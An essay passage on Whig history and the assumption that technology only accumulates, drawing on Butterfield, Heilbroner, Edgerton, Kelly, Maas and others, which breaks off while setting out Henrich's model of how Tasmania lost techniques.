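# The Whig view of history and the assumption of continuous technological progress

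## What Whig history is and what it assumes about technology

Historians write Whig history when they present the past as a progression towards the present and judge past events by what they contributed to it. The name comes from English politics, but the habit appears in most branches of history. In the history of technology, it takes the form of the accumulation assumption, which is that humanity's stock of usable techniques only grows, because people add new ones and either keep the old ones or replace them with better ones. A technique is any way of making or doing something that people can learn from one another.

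Many techniques have spread and improved over time. Gunpowder, a Chinese invention, spread across Asia and Europe, and gunmakers went on improving it for centuries. But Greek fire, a burning liquid that Byzantine warships sprayed at their enemies from the late seventh century, was lost. The Byzantines kept the recipe secret, no full copy survives, and historians still disagree about the ingredients.

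People who forecast technology by extending a curve of past improvement usually rely on the accumulation assumption, but few state it. Historians have argued about the wider habit behind it since the 1930s and have worked out fairly well which parts are errors and which are harmless or even necessary.

### The Whigs and Butterfield's complaint

The Whigs and the Tories were the two main forces in British politics from the late seventeenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. Stefan Collini, in the London Review of Books, traces the Whig version of English history to seventeenth-century parliamentary lawyers, who resisted the king by arguing that they were restoring ancient liberties. By the nineteenth century this had become the standard story of England, in which representative government and personal freedom grew without interruption under wise and moderate statesmen. The story included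 material progress from early on. Thomas Babington Macaulay, whose *History of England* began to appear in 1848, called the previous hundred and sixty years a history of "physical, of moral, and of intellectual improvement".

Herbert Butterfield, then a young historian at Cambridge, made "Whig history" a term of criticism in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). He criticized historians who side with Protestants and Whigs, praise revolutions so long as they succeed, and tell a story that ends up as "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". His complaint was partly moral, because Whig historians sort the dead into friends and enemies of progress and treat the enemies as having contributed nothing. Butterfield thought that modern liberty had come out of the clash between Catholics and Protestants, and that neither side had wanted or even imagined the result.

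The other part of Butterfield's criticism was about method, and it applies almost unchanged to technology. Every historian has to leave out most of the past, but a Whig historian keeps only what mattered for the present. What remains forms a straight line to the present, which the historian then mistakes for a discovery about the past. Butterfield called one such line, from Martin Luther to modern liberty, "merely a mental trick". A more recent name for the error is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough for someone to record them. Timelines of great inventions can lead readers into this error because their compilers choose machines that succeeded. Readers see no dead ends and may conclude that there were none.

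Butterfield did not deny that progress happens. He wrote that research into the past brings home "how crooked and perverse the ways of progress are", and how often progress seems to go astray and comes back, "if it does return", by a back door. Nick Jardine, in *Whigs and Stories* (2003), points out that Butterfield often doubted moral progress but never scientific or technological progress. Haughton (2025), in *Dispelling 'das Herbert Butterfieldproblem'*, argues that the 1931 book contains a positive theory of progress, in which improvement comes from the interaction of opposed parties and stops when one party tries to override the others. This contradicts nearly everyone else who has written on the book, most of whom think Butterfield used historical detail to discredit stories of progress altogether. The dispute matters less for technology than it might seem, because on either reading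 Butterfield objected to the idea that progress moves in a straight line, and a critic of the accumulation assumption can use his point about selection without having to doubt that techniques improve.

### How the label spread

The phrase puzzled early readers. According to a 2012 column by William Cronon, then president of the American Historical Association, Carl Becker reviewed the book and could not recall having heard the phrase before. E. H. Carr later joked that the only Whig Butterfield named was no historian, and the only historian he named was no Whig. The book might have been forgotten if the publisher had not reprinted it in 1950, after Butterfield's *Christianity and History* became a bestseller. For the next twenty-five years, most history graduate students had to read it.

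The earliest use of the label that Jardine could trace in the history of science was at a 1961 conference in Oxford. Peter Laslett, a social historian, told the historians of science there that anyone who searches the seventeenth century for men who were right by modern standards is reading history "not forwards, as it happened, but backwards". Henry Guerlac, replying for the field, accepted the danger but claimed a right to be especially curious about the ideas that prepared the way for modern science. By the mid-1970s, "Whiggish" was a routine insult among historians of science.

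The meaning of "Whig history" had shifted. Butterfield had attacked stories with heroes, villains and a fixed destination. The historians of science mostly used the term for anachronistic vocabulary, such as talk of Aristotle's "biology", and Jardine thinks they reduced a serious problem to quibbles over words. Others stretched it to cover any story of inevitable improvement. Collini notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* did not give "Whig historian" a separate entry until its supplement of the 1980s, and that its examples included a warning about labour history and women's history, which had little to do with celebrating Parliament.

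"Whig" can describe any story in which something gets better, so the label is not enough to show that a story is false. Cronon makes a related point in partly defending the Whigs. Historians who write for outsiders have to select, and Butterfield himself admitted that history becomes more Whig as it gets shorter, so historians can't avoid some Whiggishness if they want to be read. This should worry forecasters more than historians, because a chart that compresses several centuries of invention into one curve is about as short as a history can be.

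### The single avenue and the myth of progress

The economist Robert Heilbroner gave the clearest statement of the view that Butterfield's successors attacked in the history of technology. *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) examines technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Heilbroner first had to ask whether machines arrive in a fixed order, and he believed that they do. In his view, the steam mill follows the hand mill because the conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", and no society can reach nuclear power before it has passed through the age of electricity.

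Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors in different places often arrive at the same thing at about the same time, which suggests they are all working along one frontier of knowledge. Technology also makes few leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example, or trying to draw power from the atom in 1700. Finally, scientists are willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in twenty-five or fifty years. He explained the pattern by two constraints, which are that people can build only what their knowledge allows and their workshops can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for instance, had to understand steam, but they also needed someone who could make a large iron cylinder accurately enough for a piston to fit it.

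Heilbroner acknowledged that he knew of no empirical studies, limited his claim to societies that want to develop productive technology, and warned that it is easy, when reasoning about sequences, to mistake what came earlier for the cause of what came later. He also wrote that most advances look incremental "particularly in retrospect", and Butterfield had attributed the illusion to looking back in this way. The evidence from simultaneous invention holds up better, because it compares people who were alive at the same time and could not have known which of them later generations would favour. But Heilbroner also quoted a count of twenty-one basically different means of flying and four ways of making uranium explode. If inventors reached so many solutions together, the knowledge of the day probably fixed what they could attempt but left them a good deal of choice about how.

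John Staudenmaier, a Jesuit priest and historian of technology, was concerned with that choice. In 1964 his order sent him to teach on the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota. He recalled in an interview in *Invention & Technology* that he came to think the despair he saw there was partly due to contradictions between Lakota values and the values embedded in Western technologies. For *Technology's Storytellers* (1985) he analysed nearly 300 articles from *Technology and Culture*, the journal that had published Heilbroner's essay, and asked how far historians had moved away from the belief that technology advances by itself.

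He called that belief a myth, and Staudenmaier found two assumptions in it: that technical method is free of values and independent of its setting, and that technology advances along a single inevitable line, which only people who let their values interfere can delay. Staudenmaier rejected Heilbroner's avenue metaphor, arguing that the designs people and institutions choose embody particular values. In the interview, he gave the example of the American interstate highways, some of which engineers ran through the middle of cities because somebody had decided that the road mattered more than the neighbourhood. He found the myth in a 1983 advertisement by the manufacturer United Technologies, which called technology ethically neutral and longing for the primitive "utter folly", and in a transport exhibit at Disney's EPCOT park, which invited visitors to laugh at everything before about 1920.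 He concluded that many historians who placed machines in their social context had also "swallowed the old ideology of autonomous progress".

Staudenmaier and Heilbroner disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Staudenmaier's cases concern choices among feasible designs, and none of them bears on whether a society could have built a hydroelectric plant before it could cast iron. He readily accepted the physical limits, and told his interviewer to try making an internal-combustion engine out of hardwood. Heilbroner granted that a machine will "reflect, as much as mould" the social relations of work. The avenue survives only as a rough order of broad stages. To explain what drives societies through them, Heilbroner later looked to economic incentives, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe looked to competition between groups.

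### Edgerton and the technologies that people use

The historian David Edgerton thought critics and believers alike were studying the wrong thing. He argued in *From innovation to use* (1999) that most English-language history of technology is about innovation, the first use of a new idea, and that historians confuse this with technology. His book *The Shock of the Old* gives an example of what goes wrong. On 27 March 2004 NASA flew an unmanned craft, the X-43A, at about seven times the speed of sound for ten seconds, and a newspaper wrote of "a century's steady advance" since the Wright brothers. But between 1959 and 1968 pilots had flown the X-15, a rocket plane, at up to Mach 6.7. In the early 1990s one of them complained that he was still among the world's fastest aeroplane pilots and was too old for it. The B-52 that carried the X-43A into the air had also carried X-15s.

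Edgerton's retelling slightly understates the X-43A's achievement, since its engine burned oxygen from the air while the X-15 had to carry its own. But the speed record consisted of a burst of activity, a gap of more than thirty years and then a slightly faster uncrewed flight, not the steady progress the newspaper described.

When historians measure how much technologies were used, the usual chronology changes. Steam power mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, even relative to other sources of power, and Britain burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s. Since the late 1960s, manufacturers have made many more bicycles than cars each year. Edgerton thinks the horse contributed more to Nazi conquest than the V-2 rocket. Technologies can also decline and return, as cable television did when it declined in the 1950s and came back in the 1980s. The great majority of inventions never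 appear in the story, because "most inventions are never used".

Some of this evidence is consistent with the accumulation assumption. If people keep the techniques they have, we would expect the steam engine and the bicycle to stay in use for a long time. Edgerton's cases are stronger evidence against two related ideas, that new technologies promptly replace old ones and that a technology matters from the day it is invented.

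### The case for judging the past by the present

Butterfield did not follow his own advice when he turned to science. In *The Origins of Modern Science* (1949) he wrote that the Scientific Revolution "outshines everything since the rise of Christianity". Jardine remarks that the book keeps largely to the traditional canon of great discoverers, despite Butterfield's professed interest in blind alleys. The physicist Steven Weinberg found the book thoroughly whiggish and took this as a sign that Butterfield had sensed something true.

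Weinberg argued in The New York Review of Books that science differs from politics and religion because "we really can say who was right". Time has proved Copernicus right against the followers of Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre, because there is a fact about what goes round what, but nobody can show that it has proved Luther right against the Pope. Butterfield had conceded that if morality were absolute, binding in all times and places, a historian could properly tell the story of its gradual discovery. Weinberg replied that the laws of nature are binding in that way. He did not want historians to give credit for lucky guesses. Democritus was right that matter consists of atoms, but he had no observations to support the idea and no way to test it, so Weinberg credits him with no advance in method. He thinks historians should trace how people learned to learn about the world.

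David Lindberg, a historian of ancient and medieval science, held that it is unfair and pointless to judge Aristotle by how far he anticipated modern science, since Aristotle was answering his own questions. Weinberg called this nonsense, arguing that science aims to understand the world, not to satisfy the curiosity of a particular age. But he accepted much of the case against Whig history. He agreed that historians should not divide scientists into heroes and fools, or imagine that past scientists thought as we do but with less information.

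Jardine also argues, on practical grounds, that a complete ban on modern knowledge would stop historians from diagnosing the diseases of the dead or computing where the planets stood on a given night. They also could not describe any change, because describing how something began requires knowing what was still missing. Dasgupta (2021), in *Whiggism, creativity and the historiography of technoscience*, extends the defence to machines. Drawing on the history of computing, he argues that histories of invention and discovery are histories of creative work, and that this fully justifies a whiggish reading. The argument has some merit. Calling a device original already compares it with what came before, and it is hard to explain why it was important without mentioning what other people later made of it.

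Weinberg's defence of hindsight applies only partly to technology. Whether a technique works depends on nature, as the truth of a theory does, so a historian may use modern tests to find out whether a blade holds its edge. It is therefore legitimate to say that one technique did more than another, and without such comparisons nobody could identify a lost technique. But whether a technique is worth using also depends on prices, rivals, laws and tastes, so that question has no fixed answer for later generations to discover. Weinberg gives good reason to rank techniques with hindsight, but not to expect the better ones to survive.

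### Five claims inside one assumption

Talk of technological progress usually runs together several ideas that can be true or false separately:

1. Nothing is lost: once people have a technique, somebody always keeps it or has a better one.
2. The pace is steady.
3. All societies follow the same path.
4. Whatever is possible, somebody eventually builds.
5. Whatever somebody builds, people use.

Strictly speaking, the accumulation assumption is only the claim that nothing is lost. The other claims often accompany it, but a writer can easily hold one and reject another. Heilbroner believed in a common path, yet he wrote in the same essay that the Arabs had reached a high degree of technical proficiency and had since declined. A society could also keep every technique it ever had and add nothing for three hundred years, so keeping techniques does not guarantee steady progress. The philosopher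 Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities unless research and development effectively cease, but it does not imply any particular order or speed.

The aeolipile, a small steam engine that Hero of Alexandria described in antiquity, shows that the last two claims are distinct. People could build it, but it remained, in Heilbroner's phrase, an "expensive toy" for well over a thousand years.

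The claims also need different evidence. A single well-documented disappearance is enough to refute the strict version of "nothing is lost". Its defenders can then say that losses are rare, brief or confined to small places, which makes the argument one about frequency. Edgerton's remark about unused inventions refutes the strict version of the claim about use. To test whether there is one path, historians have to look for real alternatives, which Edgerton finds nearly everywhere. In the first years of the twentieth century, petrol cars were briefly less common in the United States than steam or electric ones, and aircraft designers went from wood to metal largely because they believed that metal was the material of the future. The claim that somebody will build whatever is possible is the hardest to test, because its defenders can always say that a machine nobody has built will be built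 later.

### Kinds of loss

"Lost technology" is a phrase that people use for several quite different situations, and the differences decide what a case can prove.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost technique | Nobody can carry it out any longer, and people would have to work it out again | The Byzantine recipe for Greek fire |
| Lapsed capability | A society once did it and still has the records, but could not do it now without rebuilding skills, suppliers and plant | Flying the X-15, which made its last flight in 1968 |
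| Abandoned technique | People stopped using it, whether or not they could still carry it out | The electric cars that drivers gave up for petrol ones in the early twentieth century |
| Uneconomic technology | It works, but it costs more than enough people will pay for what it does | Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which only the state airlines of Britain and France bought |
| Refused technology | People had strong reasons to pursue it but held back because of rules, ethics, politics or fear of harm | The nuclear power station that Austria finished at Zwentendorf and, after a referendum in 1978, never started |

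A technique can also be lost locally or globally. In a local loss, one society loses a technique that others keep. Potters in Britain, for example, stopped using the wheel after Roman rule ended in the fifth century, while potters around the Mediterranean continued to use it. In a global loss, the technique disappears everywhere, as Greek fire did. The accumulation assumption concerns humanity's whole stock of techniques, so a local loss can ruin the people who suffer it without contradicting the assumption, provided that somebody elsewhere keeps the technique and the first society can eventually relearn it.

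The categories in the table overlap, and a technique can move between them. Makers may abandon a technique because it is unprofitable, and it becomes lost if the last people who know it die without teaching anyone. It is also common for abandoned techniques to return to use. Electric cars were never a lost technique, because engineers kept building electric milk floats and industrial vehicles throughout the twentieth century, and manufacturers now sell electric cars by the million.

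None of these terms measures how much a loss matters. Edgerton borrows a measure from economic historians, who value a technology by the gap between it and the best alternative. In the best-known case, Robert Fogel estimated that without railways American output in 1890 would have been less than 5 per cent lower, because canals and wagons would have carried much of the traffic. The country would have reached the same level in 1891 or 1892. By the same reasoning, a society that loses a technique loses only the difference between it and the next best one it still has. That difference is almost nothing for one of several ways of fastening paper, but it can be the whole value of the technique where people have no second method, as with some medicines.

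## Why techniques usually accumulate

In 2011 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, claimed on American public radio that no species of technology had ever gone extinct worldwide. Many people tried to find a counterexample. According to Matthijs Maas, in *Technically Lost*, they suggested eight-track tape players, the planks that Roman sailors used to board enemy ships and the memory devices of 1950s jukeboxes, but all of them turned out to survive somewhere. Kelly's own examples of survival included hand spinning in Bolivia and oxcarts in Burma.

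The claim is too strong. Maas, who studies the governance of technology, counts Girolamo Segato's method of turning dead bodies into something like stone among the genuine losses. Segato, a nineteenth-century Italian anatomist, kept the method secret and died without passing it on. Other techniques may have vanished without a trace, so nobody could list them. But genuine losses were harder to find than books about lost wonders suggest. Most known techniques survive, and the stock of them usually grows. This happens for several reasons, each of which depends on conditions that some societies have lacked.

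### Copying the best practitioner

People learn most techniques from somebody who already practises them, and those who have a choice tend to copy whoever does it best. A learner can therefore pick up in a few years what earlier generations took centuries to work out, and has the rest of a working life to improve on it. In the magazine Asterisk, Étienne Fortier-Dubois, who is compiling a chart of the whole history of technology, gives an example from gunmaking. Gunsmiths already had gunpowder when, in the sixteenth century, they developed the wheellock, which made sparks by spinning a metal wheel against pyrite, and the snaplock, which struck flint on steel with a sprung arm. The flintlock then improved on the snaplock.

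Copying can improve a craft even when most copies are worse than the original. Suppose each of a master's pupils ends up between four points worse than the master and one point better, with all six whole-point results equally likely. The average pupil is a point and a half worse. But if the master has twenty pupils, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will be better than the master, and the next generation can copy the best pupil.

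In a small workshop with two pupils, the chance of an improvement falls to 31 per cent, and there is a 44 per cent chance that both will be worse than the master. After several such generations the craft may have declined, even though everyone copied as well as they could. Some anthropologists explain the simple toolkit of Aboriginal Tasmanians this way, since rising seas had cut them off from the mainland.

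Copying also fails when practitioners keep a technique secret, because few people are then able to teach it to others again. Maas reports that McDonald's lost track of the recipe for its "special sauce" after changing the formula in 1991, and had to work with a supplier to reverse-engineer it in 2004.

### Combining techniques

People also make new techniques by combining old ones. The film camera, for example, derives partly from the gun. Fortier-Dubois traces it back to Samuel Colt's revolver. The French astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolver's rotating mechanism in 1874 to take a rapid series of photographs of Venus crossing the sun. Étienne-Jules Marey, a physiologist, followed Janssen with a "photographic gun" for studying how animals move. Marey's design probably influenced the camera that Thomas Edison's laboratory produced in 1891.

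A larger stock of techniques can be combined in many more ways. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs, twenty make 190 and a hundred make 4,950. The number of pairs among *n* techniques is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the pairs. If a fixed share of pairs were useful, and people tried them all, invention would speed up as the stock grew. Losing techniques also removes a disproportionate share of the possible pairs. A society that falls from twenty techniques to ten loses half its techniques but more than three-quarters of its possible pairs.

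Only a tiny share of the possible combinations is useful, however. Fortier-Dubois's chart has more than 1,550 technologies, which make about 1.2 million pairs, and he has recorded a little over 1,700 links between them. The chart is unfinished, and a link is not quite the same as a combination, but even ten times as many links would leave nearly all the pairs unlinked. Somebody has to sort the good pairs from the bad, so once the stock of techniques is large, the limit on new ones is likely to be the number of people who have the time and a reason to experiment.

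A society can also have all the components of an invention without combining them. Glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old and water clocks are older, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338. Sometimes the supporting industries are missing. Heilbroner described Charles Babbage's calculating machine as "a machine born too soon", and argued that a new machine succeeds only if many other industries can change their products to fit it. That takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital, both of which societies build up slowly.

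Isolated people can't combine techniques they have never encountered. Kelly (2010) estimates in "Convergence", a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, that new techniques in prehistory may have spread only a few miles a year. A Chinese invention might have taken a thousand years to reach Europe, and it would not have reached America.

### Copies in many places

A technique is much less likely to disappear when several societies in contact with one another practise it. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each society has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing a technique in any century. A society on its own then has a 65 per cent chance of losing it within a thousand years. If five societies practise it, and any that lose it relearn it from the others before the next century begins, the technique disappears only if all five lose it in the same century. The chance of that is 0.1 to the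 fifth power, or one in 100,000, in any given century, and about one in 10,000 over a thousand years.

Contact between the societies matters most in this example. If the five never meet, none of them can relearn the technique from another, and the chance that all five have lost it by the end of the thousand years is 12 per cent. That is much lower than the 65 per cent for a single society, but more than a thousand times the risk for five societies that stay in touch.

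The calculation also assumes that the losses are independent, but a plague, a war or a collapse of trade can strike several societies at once. If there were a 1 per cent chance in each century of a disaster that destroyed the technique everywhere, the risk over a thousand years would be nearly 10 per cent, however many societies practised it. Trade lowers the risk of permanent loss by letting societies relearn from one another, but it can also raise it by making them depend on the same suppliers and routes.

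A society can relearn a lost technique from outsiders. The ancient Greeks had the crossbow, but by the twelfth century their Byzantine heirs seem to have regarded it as a new barbarian weapon, according to the historian Beatrice Heuser, whom Maas quotes.

Writing and printing add copies of knowledge within a single society. Suppose a copy of a book has a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If a scribe makes one copy, the text will probably vanish, but if a printer makes 500 and sells them in different towns, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will last. Before printing, a text survived only if people kept recopying it. Maas cites an estimate that perhaps 98 or 99 per cent of ancient Greek and Roman literature is lost.

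Techniques for copying texts can also be lost. Printers in the medieval Middle East used cast tin plates from the ninth century to the fourteenth, and their industry disappeared so completely that scholars learned only recently that it had existed. A surviving text may also go unused. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity appeared in 1865, but biologists ignored it for 35 years because, as Kelly explains, it did not answer the questions they were asking.

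The First World War offers a test of what exchange between countries adds. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger that compared scientific papers from the two sides. After 1914 journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. The titles of papers from opposing countries also grew less alike each year until the war ended. Both sides went on doing science, so knowledge was not lost, but a few years of poor communication were enough for their research to start to diverge, even though these were rich countries with printing presses and universities.

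### Rivalry between societies

Copies make it possible to keep a technique, but people also need a reason to go on using it, and competition often gives them one. Allan Dafoe bases a theory of technological determinism on competition. Most writers use that term to dismiss an opponent, but Dafoe uses it for claims that put more weight than usual on technology's tendency to develop by its own logic (autonomy), its tendency to change the society that uses it (social shaping), or both.

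A person can accept one of these ideas without the other. Someone who thinks that inventors find devices in a fixed order, but that each society uses them as it likes, accepts autonomy but rejects the idea that technology shapes society. Someone who thinks that governments choose which machines to build, and must then live with consequences they did not choose, rejects autonomy but accepts that technology shapes society. Heilbroner accepted much of both ideas. The assumption that techniques accumulate needs only a weak form of autonomy, because it concerns whether the stock of techniques grows, not how those techniques affect society.

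Historians have mostly resisted both claims. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that historians who have closely studied the origins of technologies generally regard them as social products that democracies can control. Dafoe answers that both camps can be right at different scales of analysis. Historians who study one machine over ten years find that designers, customers and officials could have chosen differently, while those who compare continents over a thousand years find similar techniques spreading almost everywhere.

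Work on nuclear fission during the Second World War shows the difference. Secrecy and enmity kept the research teams apart, yet the historian Spencer Weart found that six of them, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, had each worked out the four-factor formula, which is used to judge whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. Kelly concludes that the formula was inevitable at the time. But four of the teams treated it as mere theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those teams went on to build the bomb.

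Dafoe calls the mechanism behind the large-scale pattern "military–economic adaptationism". Societies adopt different techniques and institutions, some of which make a society richer or better at war. Societies that neglect these lose ground to those that adopt them, and eventually they either copy their rivals or fall under their control. The survivors become more alike, even if no one planned or wanted this. Dafoe treats this mechanism as one case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which other social pressures can also do the selecting. Theories that emphasise human choice are also special cases of it.

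Rivalry protects only techniques that help a society win, so it would do little to preserve a beautiful way of weaving. This protection weakens when a society has no dangerous rivals, which is one explanation for why Japan let its gunmaking dwindle after 1600. The argument is also prone to survivorship bias, a weakness Butterfield would have recognised. Maas warns of this in *No True Scotland* and points out that states sometimes fell to enemies who lacked their technology, as some did to the Sea Peoples, who raided the eastern Mediterranean at the end of the Bronze Age. If historians assume that the winners must have had the more useful techniques, no defeat could count against the theory. To test it, they would have to decide which techniques were useful before looking at who survived.

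### Markets

Firms compete more often than armies fight. Heilbroner argued that no institution systematically steered inventors towards better production until markets and private property did. Market considerations came to govern whether people improved and adopted a technique, and how it spread. Because no one directed this process, technical change took on what he called an "automatic" aspect. Organised science further encouraged it from the middle of the nineteenth century.

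This implies that technical change was less regular before capitalism, and Heilbroner agreed in a later essay. He wrote that pre-capitalist change looks "more contingent" than change under an "economic force field", and that historians can therefore say more about the path of technology in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. Peter Perdue, a historian of China, objected that agrarian societies were far from static. Maas adds that slower change may make the effects of a single invention easier to see, because the next one took longer to arrive.

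Perdue's objection is about how much changed, while Heilbroner's claim was about how predictable the change was, so both may be right. Predictability matters more to forecasters. Most of the smooth improvement curves they extend come from the past two or three centuries, when market competition was unusually strong. These curves are good evidence of what happens under strong competition, but weaker evidence for other periods or for technologies with few buyers.

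Markets do not help a technique spread when there is no demand for it. According to Heilbroner, French makers introduced interchangeable parts first and English makers did so independently, but the system did not take root in either country because governments and customers showed little interest. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner also thought that slavery generally discouraged machinery, because owners with cheap labour gain little by saving it. Markets can also work against accumulation, because firms stop using techniques that are no longer profitable.

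### Inventors who arrive together

A technique that everybody has forgotten can still be reinvented. Independent inventions of the same thing give some idea of how likely this is. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases in 1922, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later assembled 1,546. Kelly's survey adds many more, including six inventors of the thermometer and 23 of the incandescent bulb before Edison. He concludes that the broad course of technology is predetermined but its details are not. The founders of the AI company Mechanize go further, concluding that attempts to steer technology can only delay it.

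Simonton's data do not quite support this. The numbers of inventions with two, three, four or more discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. In this pattern, some possible inventions have no discoverer. If each possible invention had one discoverer on average in a given period, 26 per cent would have two or more, 37 per cent would have exactly one and 37 per cent would have none. Many inventions could therefore have been missed even though many others were made more than once, and nobody can list the missed ones.

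Kelly also looked for a common order of invention by comparing regions that had little contact. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia and Australia. With a statistician's help, Kelly found that they appeared in almost the same order in the three regions, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding the Americas, where people had made 22 of the 53, lowered the correlation to 0.85. Some of the order follows from logic, since nobody makes an axe before mastering blades, but logic doesn't explain why rock art always came before sewing.

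These figures are striking, but Troeng's list contains only innovations that appeared in all three regions. It omits inventions unique to one region, which would count against a single path. The comparison shows that shared inventions tended to come in the same order, but not what fraction of inventions the regions shared.

A better test starts from a list compiled for another purpose. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105 of them, or 55 per cent, at least two people had described a workable mechanism, made a serious attempt or succeeded. For 72, or 38 per cent, at least two had succeeded or come close. The rate was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions. Potter admits it was often hard to tell whether efforts were independent. Thomas Hancock, for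 example, seems to have developed vulcanised rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

Simultaneous discovery is far less common in ordinary research. Clancy estimates that 2 or 3 per cent of scientific papers report a discovery that another team made at about the same time. Between 1998 and 2014, disputes over who had invented something first affected about 0.02 per cent of American patents. These figures are probably lower than Potter's because a list of historic inventions is full of problems that everybody knows to be important, and such problems attract many people.

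Clancy uses these rates to estimate roughly how long the world would wait for a discovery if its first discoverer gave up. If there is a 2 or 3 per cent chance each year that someone else will make it, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years. With a 10 per cent chance each year, which may be more realistic for an important idea, the figure drops to 12 per cent. Clancy therefore thinks that the main body of knowledge would have developed in much the same way, but that its details could easily have been different. The discoveries most easily missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

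The same reasoning applies to a lost technique, but these rates come from modern societies with many researchers. A small or poor society would take much longer to rediscover one. And people look for a lost technique only if they still want what it did.

### What a tech tree can show

Fortier-Dubois calls his chart a historical tech tree, a term from strategy games. In the board game *Civilization* (1980) and Sid Meier's computer game of the same name (1991), players unlock technologies in a set order. Critics complain that this teaches players to see progress as linear and heading towards a goal. Fortier-Dubois thinks the criticism is fair for the games, but that real technologies do have a similar structure. Mathematicians call it a directed acyclic graph, in which links run from earlier technologies to later ones and never loop back.

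Such a graph can have many branches, and the links often cross between fields. Punch cards for silk looms combined paper with a mechanism from musical organs. They led to the Jacquard loom, which inspired Babbage, and to the machines that processed the 1890 American census. The graph is therefore good evidence that inventions depend on earlier ones, but much weaker evidence that they had to happen, since it leaves out links that people could have made but didn't. Fortier-Dubois says that nobody can extrapolate from it to the next big technology.

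He also leaves out most of the spread of technologies and most small improvements. When several people invented the same thing, he usually includes only the first invention, but writing appears more than once because its separate inventions had different consequences. By default, he dates an invention to its first practical version.

These choices are reasonable for a chart of origins, but they mean the tree cannot show a loss. A technology stays on it after people stop making it, so the total would keep rising even if half the technologies on it had died out. Gaps can also disappear. Oleg Losev, a Soviet scientist, had a working light-emitting diode in 1927, and two American companies reinvented it in 1962. Whichever year a chart gives for the invention, it leaves out the thirty-five years in between.

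## Loss when too few people practise a skill

Anthropologists who argue that a small population can lose techniques that a larger one would keep usually begin with Tasmania. People walked there from the Australian mainland about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended, the sea rose over the land bridge, eventually leaving a strait some 200 kilometres wide. The Tasmanians then lived without outside contact until European explorers came in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The explorers found 4,000 or 5,000 people whose technology was simpler than that of any other society of the time and lacked some things their ancestors had made.

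Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that complex skills gradually disappear when there are too few people to learn from. This would explain the Tasmanian losses without assuming that Tasmanians were less clever than other people. He also derived a formula for how many people is too few. The formula is one of the best-known results in the study of cultural evolution, but archaeologists and anthropologists have disputed nearly every part of it.

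### What disappeared from Tasmania

According to Henrich, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items at the time of European contact. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians across Bass Strait had nearly all the same tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, multi-pronged fishing spears, nets, string bags and sewn-bark canoes.

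This gap does not prove that the Tasmanians lost anything, because mainlanders could have invented some of their tools after the sea rose. The evidence of loss is strongest for bone tools, which people in Tasmania were making at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every one in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, and no European observer mentioned any.

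The loss of warm clothing is an inference. The Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease or ochre on their bare skin, while people in southern Australia wrapped themselves in possum-skin cloaks. Wear marks on ancient bone tools suggest that people used some of them to make cold-weather clothes, so the skills of making bone tools and warm clothing may have disappeared together.

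Fishing is a more doubtful case. Between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, fish seem to have supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat, but by 3,800 years ago fish bones had disappeared from sites all over Tasmania. Europeans later found that the islanders were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. The archaeologist Everett Bassett suggested that the early Tasmanians had never fished, and that the bones came from the stomachs of seals they had butchered. Henrich replied that fish bones are missing from the later layers even though seal bones continue. The old claim that the Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire is probably wrong for at least some groups.

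Henrich wrote only that the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" hafted tools (blades fixed to a handle), barbed spears, nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs. The loss of bone tools is well documented and the loss of warm clothing is probable, but whether they lost most of the other items on the list is uncertain. Every loss was local, because mainlanders kept the techniques.

Over the same period, Tasmanian stone tools improved. Their makers produced smaller, finer tools and brought the stone from further away. Any good explanation has to account for this improvement as well as the losses.

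### Henrich's model

A skill can be lost when too few people practise it, by the same mechanism that makes a craft likely to decline in a workshop with two pupils and improve in one with twenty. Henrich turned this mechanism into a formula in four steps.

1. Each of *N* learners reaches some level of skill. The levels follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided hump with a long tail of unusually good results. The number β measures how widely they spread.
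2. In such a distribution, the best of *N* people is on average β × ln *N* above the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm.
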